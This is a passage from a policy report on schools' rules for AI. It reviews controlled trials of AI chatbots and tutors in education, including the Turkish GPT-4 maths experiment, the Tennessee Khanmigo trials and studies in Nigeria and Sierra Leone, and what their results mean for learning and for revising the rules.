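The AI Act has the clearest revision procedure of all these rules. The 2024 text requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission can add a use, or remove one that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that people's overall protection doesn't fall. This sets a test for removing a use, though the Commission has to decide what counts as significant.

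Norway's directorate must keep its recommendations under continuous review, but the government gave no end date and didn't say what result would change the limits. A review described as continuous can easily never take place. The Chinese guidelines are labelled as a 2025 edition, which implies that others may follow, but they don't specify what finding would allow younger pupils to use the tools. New York's moratorium has an end date but no published threshold for lifting it.

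Norway will struggle to learn much from its primary schools, for the same reasons as New York. The schools all received the same advice at once, in a year when the youngest pupils were also supposed to spend less time on screens.

Grades 8 to 10 offer a better opportunity for comparison, because pupils there may start only after their teachers have learned enough, and schools can't all train their teachers at once. If the directorate chose at random which schools got training first, it could compare their pupils' unaided writing with that of pupils at schools still waiting. It could also announce in advance what difference would lead it to extend permission to grade 7 or withdraw it from grade 8.

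## What controlled trials have found about AI and learning

While governments supplied AI to pupils or restricted it, researchers ran experiments that gave it to only some pupils. The best known began in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

### The Turkish maths experiment

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 practise maths with or without GPT-4. About 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths.

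In each session, a teacher first went over a topic at the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems, and finally sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Only the practice differed between the groups:

- Some classes had just their textbooks and notes.
- Some also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT.
- Some had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

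The table shows the average scores implied by the researchers' estimates, which allow for pupils' earlier marks.

| Group | Practice | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. As an effect size, the fall in exam scores is:

$$\frac{0.267 - 0.321}{0.277} \approx -0.19$$

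GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about where they were.

The unaided exam separated what pupils had learned from how well they performed with the tool. A teacher who marked only the practice work would have thought that GPT Base helped pupils greatly. The calculator meta-analyses also separated the two, but found that on average calculators did little harm to unaided arithmetic.

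Bastani and colleagues think pupils who used GPT Base did badly in the exam mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot could also have misled them, since it answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. However, its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, did not significantly widen the gap on the matching exam problems.

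Pupils with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. A pilot that relied on a survey of pupils would have got both results wrong.

GPT Tutor avoided the plain chatbot's harm to exam scores but didn't raise them, so this evidence mainly supports using it in place of a plain chatbot. GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' solutions, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Students took the exam right after the practice, so nobody knows how long the gap in scores lasted.

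### The Stanford reviews

A team at Stanford University collects research on AI in schools and picks out the studies that can show cause and effect. Some are randomised trials, and others are quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare users with similar non-users without randomly assigning anyone to either group.

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues counted 20 strong causal papers among 818. None of the 20 studied pupils' use of AI in American schools. Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review on 10 November and counted 52 strong causal papers, 42 of which covered students' own use of AI. Five of the new papers included pupils in American schools.

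Only two of those five studies assigned pupils to AI at random. Two more were quasi-experiments on Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing, and together covered about 4,800 sixth-graders. Coursemojo users scored higher on state tests, though in one of the studies they did no better on a separate test. The fifth is Rismanchian and colleagues' analysis of ALEKS maths records.

Walker and colleagues concluded that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them. Neither kind of use helps consistently, and there is still no evidence on whether AI can improve learning in the long term.

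The reviewers point out several limits. Their collection consists mainly of preprints, papers posted before a journal has checked them, so it may miss papers that appeared only in journals. An AI model did the first screening and may have excluded good studies. Most of the new research also took place in universities, where students are older than school pupils and have chosen to be there. Google's charitable arm helped to pay for the review, although its conclusions do not particularly favor AI.

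### Two trials in Tennessee

The longest trial in ordinary schools, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), came out in August, too late for the review. It tested Khan Academy's free online maths exercises together with Khanmigo, the American non-profit's AI tutor, which gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. The trial ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use both tools in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included maths software without a chatbot.

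The Khan Academy programme, which included the AI tutor Khanmigo, raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, at about $15 per pupil. That gain is roughly a third of a year's learning by the OECD's rule of thumb. But earlier estimates for Khan Academy without Khanmigo imply a similar gain from the same amount of practice, so the AI tutor may have added nothing.

Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo may explain this result. According to the message logs, almost every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

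The researchers can't attribute the gain to AI, so this trial, which had public and charitable funding, doesn't refute Mayor Mamdani's claim that only company-funded studies had found benefits at this age.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much shorter trial in the same district in March 2026. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils practised maths for one lesson on a program called NUMI. Whether a pupil's version included an AI tutor was decided at random, as was whether pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

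Pupils with the AI tutor completed fewer questions but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. On a test a week later, they did no better overall. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on one type of question they had practised, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. Philip Oreopoulos told FutureEd, an education think tank, that there were "at least some hints" of value compared with having no AI.

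A trial this large would probably have detected a big effect from a single lesson, but it can't rule out a small effect that would build up over a year.

### Trials that found gains

Four other trials found clearer benefits, though each leaves some doubt about how much of the credit belongs to AI.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the computer labs were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a short test, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

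Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the immediate test and 0.21 higher a week later. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the later one about one time in fifteen. Cheating may explain some of the immediate gap, since more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces that gap to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating is less of a concern for the later result.

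In *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform* (2026), Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues tested a Google tool called Learn Your Way on 60 high-school students from the Chicago area. Nearly all the researchers worked for Google. Half the students read a digital textbook chapter about the adolescent brain. The others used Learn Your Way, which turned the same chapter into shorter sections, slides, audio and quizzes. The AI group averaged 9.2 out of 12 on an immediate test, against 8.2 for the textbook group. On a test three to seven days later, it averaged 4.7 out of 6, against 4.0. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation.

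However, the AI group studied for 31 minutes on average and the textbook group for 22. The researchers found no sign that study time explained the scores, but with 60 students they could easily have missed an effect. The textbook readers also had no quizzes, and a printed sheet of good questions might have helped them as much as the AI helped the other group.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria. Over six weeks in mid-2024, pupils in their first year of senior secondary school attended after-school English classes with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They gained 0.23 standard deviations more than the control group in English, and 0.31 more on a wider test that also covered AI and digital skills. Teachers chose the opening prompts, helped pupils as they worked and led a discussion at the end, so the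 trial measured the combined effect of extra teaching and the chatbot.

Some accounts convert such gains into years of schooling, which makes them sound very large. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, an article on the forum LessWrong, traces the conversion to a World Bank estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in literacy per school year. At that rate, a gain of 0.31 equals one and a half to two years of schooling. This result reflects how little pupils normally learn in those schools as much as it reflects the effect of Copilot.

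In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half of their maths lessons, with pupils working in pairs towards goals their teacher had set. Walker and colleagues report that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with larger gains for pupils who were already stronger.

In both African trials, a teacher directed how pupils used the chatbot. In Tennessee, pupils mostly decided for themselves whether to ask for help, which may be why they used Khanmigo so little.

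### When teachers use the AI

New York and Norway aimed their limits mainly at pupils. A trial in Turkey suggests that teachers' use can also affect pupils.

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) reports a ten-week trial in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and about 2,800 pupils in grades 5 to 12 at a chain of private schools. Some of the teachers received a chatbot for preparing lessons and other teaching tasks. Their pupils were 0.11 standard deviations less motivated and rated their courses as less enjoyable, interesting and important. Average exam scores did not change overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

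Nobody had told the pupils in this trial that their teachers were using AI, so the drop in motivation can't simply be a reaction to finding out. The headline of Meltzer's Chalkbeat report on the Stanford review, *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, could suggest otherwise.

FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that Alp Sungu suspects strong teachers rewrite what the chatbot produces and weak ones use it as it is. This is a guess, because the researchers did not watch lessons or examine the material. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared one chatbot with whatever teachers chose.

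The results of an earlier trial in England looked more favourable. ChatGPT saved science teachers 25 minutes a week on preparation, and the researchers found no drop in the quality of their lesson plans. Sungu and colleagues' results are a reason to check how much pupils learn as well as the quality of the plans.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. The experiments differed greatly in their tools, pupils and tests, so a school could get a result well outside that range.

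The most popular explanation for the differences is that students use AI in different ways. At Middlebury, students who mainly asked the chatbot to explain things kept their advantage a week later. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays at first but lost their advantage when they wrote without it. This comparison is very weak evidence on its own, because students chose how to use the chatbot and only 9% of AI users, about half a dozen people, mainly had it write for them. It does fit with the Turkish trial, in which pupils asked for answers. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to assign some students to ask for explanations and others to ask for finished work.

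The design of the tool matters too, though researchers don't yet know which features help. In Turkey, GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm that GPT Base did. Yet in a later trial by Cao and colleagues, American college students who immediately got answers and explanations from GPT-5 did better on a test than students who first had to work through encouragement and hints. In Germany, pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from standard ChatGPT as from a version with added study advice. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether a company calls its product a tutor. GPT Tutor was given teachers' solutions, which many educational chatbots lack.

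Pupils' age might also explain some of the differences, but there is too little evidence to say how. The youngest pupils in any of the review's 42 studies of student use were in grade 5, so none of these studies directly tests the rules that Norway and China have set for younger children. Undergraduates may find it easier than younger pupils to ask good questions and spot mistakes. In one American trial, the students who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned the most from it. These skills probably improve with age and knowledge, which partly supports Norway's argument that pupils should learn the basics first.

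Another reason is what the comparison group was doing. In an English trial with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot, even though pupils preferred the chatbot. Note-taking is a demanding comparison, so discussing a text with a chatbot might still work better than rereading it, which is what many pupils would do at home.

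Trials also differ in how soon they test pupils. The Turkish pupils sat their exam in the same session, and most follow-up tests elsewhere came within about a week. In a Brazilian trial with 85 business students, those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They had also spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, which may explain why they remembered less. A trial with nearly 29,000 online economics students in Turkey found that personalised AI messages raised midterm scores slightly but made no clear difference to final exam scores.

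*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, shows how hard it is to measure lasting effects. Pupils switched between AI-drafted and human tutoring from one session to the next. This design works well for comparing single sessions, but it can't show what a year of either would do. The researchers wrote that they would need a different approach to measure long-term effects.

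The trials most relevant to a principal deciding whether a chatbot should comment on ninth-graders' essays tested automated feedback. In German schools, pupils in grades 10 and 11 revised their English essays about equally well whether the comments came from GPT-4 or a teacher, and they wrote equally well afterwards. In a large Brazilian trial from before ChatGPT, a year of automated comments improved high-school pupils' essays compared with no comments. These results are encouraging for a tool that only comments, but they don't cover what happens when pupils can also have the chatbot write the essay.

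### The age of the evidence

Bastani and colleagues published their results within a year, which is quick for an education trial, but a ninth-grader who took part is now in twelfth grade. The table shows when pupils or teachers used the AI and when the results came out.

| Trial | When they used it | AI | Results out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | GPT-4 | July 2024 |
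| De Simone and colleagues | Mid-2024 | Copilot, on GPT-4 | May 2025 |
| Sungu and colleagues | Spring 2025 | GPT-4o | June 2026 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Spring 2025 | GPT-4o | July 2026 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Autumn 2024 to spring 2026 | Khanmigo | August 2026 |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | March 2026 | NUMI's tutor | August 2026 |

Pupils no longer use most of these models. The newest OpenAI model in the Stanford review's summaries of the trials is GPT-5, but Walker and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to help edit the review. Google is already on Gemini 4. Old results also continue to be cited for years. Atagün reports in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* that the OECD's 2026 education outlook still used the 2023 Turkish experiment to illustrate its warning.

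GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish school's problems wrong, whereas Google's search chatbot completed every assignment in the Common Sense Media test. With a chatbot like that, the GPT Base pupils would have scored much higher in practice, but nobody can tell from the 2023 data how they would have done in the exam. Correct solutions are better to learn from than wrong ones, but a pupil who trusts the answer has even less reason to work it out.

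In a longer trial, the product can also change before the results are published. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default. After the trial, it began a wider redesign because pupils had not been seeking the tutor's help. Schools that read the results in August were reading about a version that Khan Academy was already replacing.

### Trials under way

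The three trials that the Education Endowment Foundation has planned for English schools in 2027 will use more current tools. One is the trial of science revision. Another will compare Year 9 pupils who use Gemini's Guided Learning mode for their maths homework for six weeks with pupils who have the usual homework support. Up to 51 schools will take part, and pupils will sit an assessment in class.

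The other, led by the University of Leeds in up to 20 schools, will compare Year 9 biology lessons with and without AI and test pupils again about three weeks later. It will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI, which is useful to know because the Turkish pupils judged their own learning so badly.

These trials will still be too late for some decisions. American schools must decide about Google's AI search in January, and the trial of Guided Learning for homework will start in spring at the earliest. If the analysis takes a year, as it did for several of the trials above, the results will arrive in 2028.

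Some American results should come sooner. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes independent evaluations of AI tools for the 2025–26 school year, covering about 21,000 pupils in 14 states. Accelerate, which funds research on tutoring, commissioned the evaluations and has promised to publish a summary of every study, including the disappointing ones. Suppliers and districts agreed to take part before they knew the results. These arrangements guard against the common problem of companies publicising only their successes.

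The studies are quasi-experiments, so gains that seem to come from a tool could instead come from keener pupils or teachers. The tools appear to include Quill, which New York is piloting this year. If so, New York could have outside evidence on Quill before the city's coalition reports in April.

### Which findings should last

The numbers in these studies are the most likely to go out of date. The effect size of −0.19 was measured with GPT-4 over four sessions at one school. Findings about how often a chatbot is wrong, whether its comments are as good as a teacher's, or how particular products rank may change with the next release.

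There is some evidence that the choice of AI model may make little difference to learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference in effects between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The suggested reason is that the tasks seldom needed more than the older model could do. But this result doesn't prove that the two models have the same effect, and both are now old.

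Findings that depend mainly on people should last longer. Pupils will probably keep asking for answers when they can get them and overestimating how much they have learned. Good work done with a tool will still be poor evidence of what a pupil can do without it, as it was with calculators fifty years ago. A better AI model makes a gap between assisted work and unaided ability more likely, because it can do more of the work.

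The finding that pupils seldom ask an AI tutor for help is harder to classify, because it has a human cause but designers can work around it. Pupils might use a tutor far more if it offered help after every mistake instead of only when they clicked for it, but they might also learn to ignore the automatic help.

The results for tutors that withhold answers show what happens when pupils have no other AI available, a condition that many schools can't meet. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that pupils used only the program they had been given. Pupils at home can switch to another chatbot, however good the tutor's model is.

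A trial long enough to detect slow effects on learning may take too long to give results for a current AI tool. The NUMI trial took one lesson and a short test, and its results appeared within five months, when the version that pupils had used was probably still fairly current. But a trial that short would have missed the slow fall in entrance-exam scores among the Chinese pupils. A two-year trial can detect such a fall, but the tool will have changed by the time the trial ends.

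A district could get some of both by repeating a short trial every March with whatever chatbot its pupils are using at the time, and testing the earlier groups again each year. If it reused some questions, it could also see whether newer models were changing the result.
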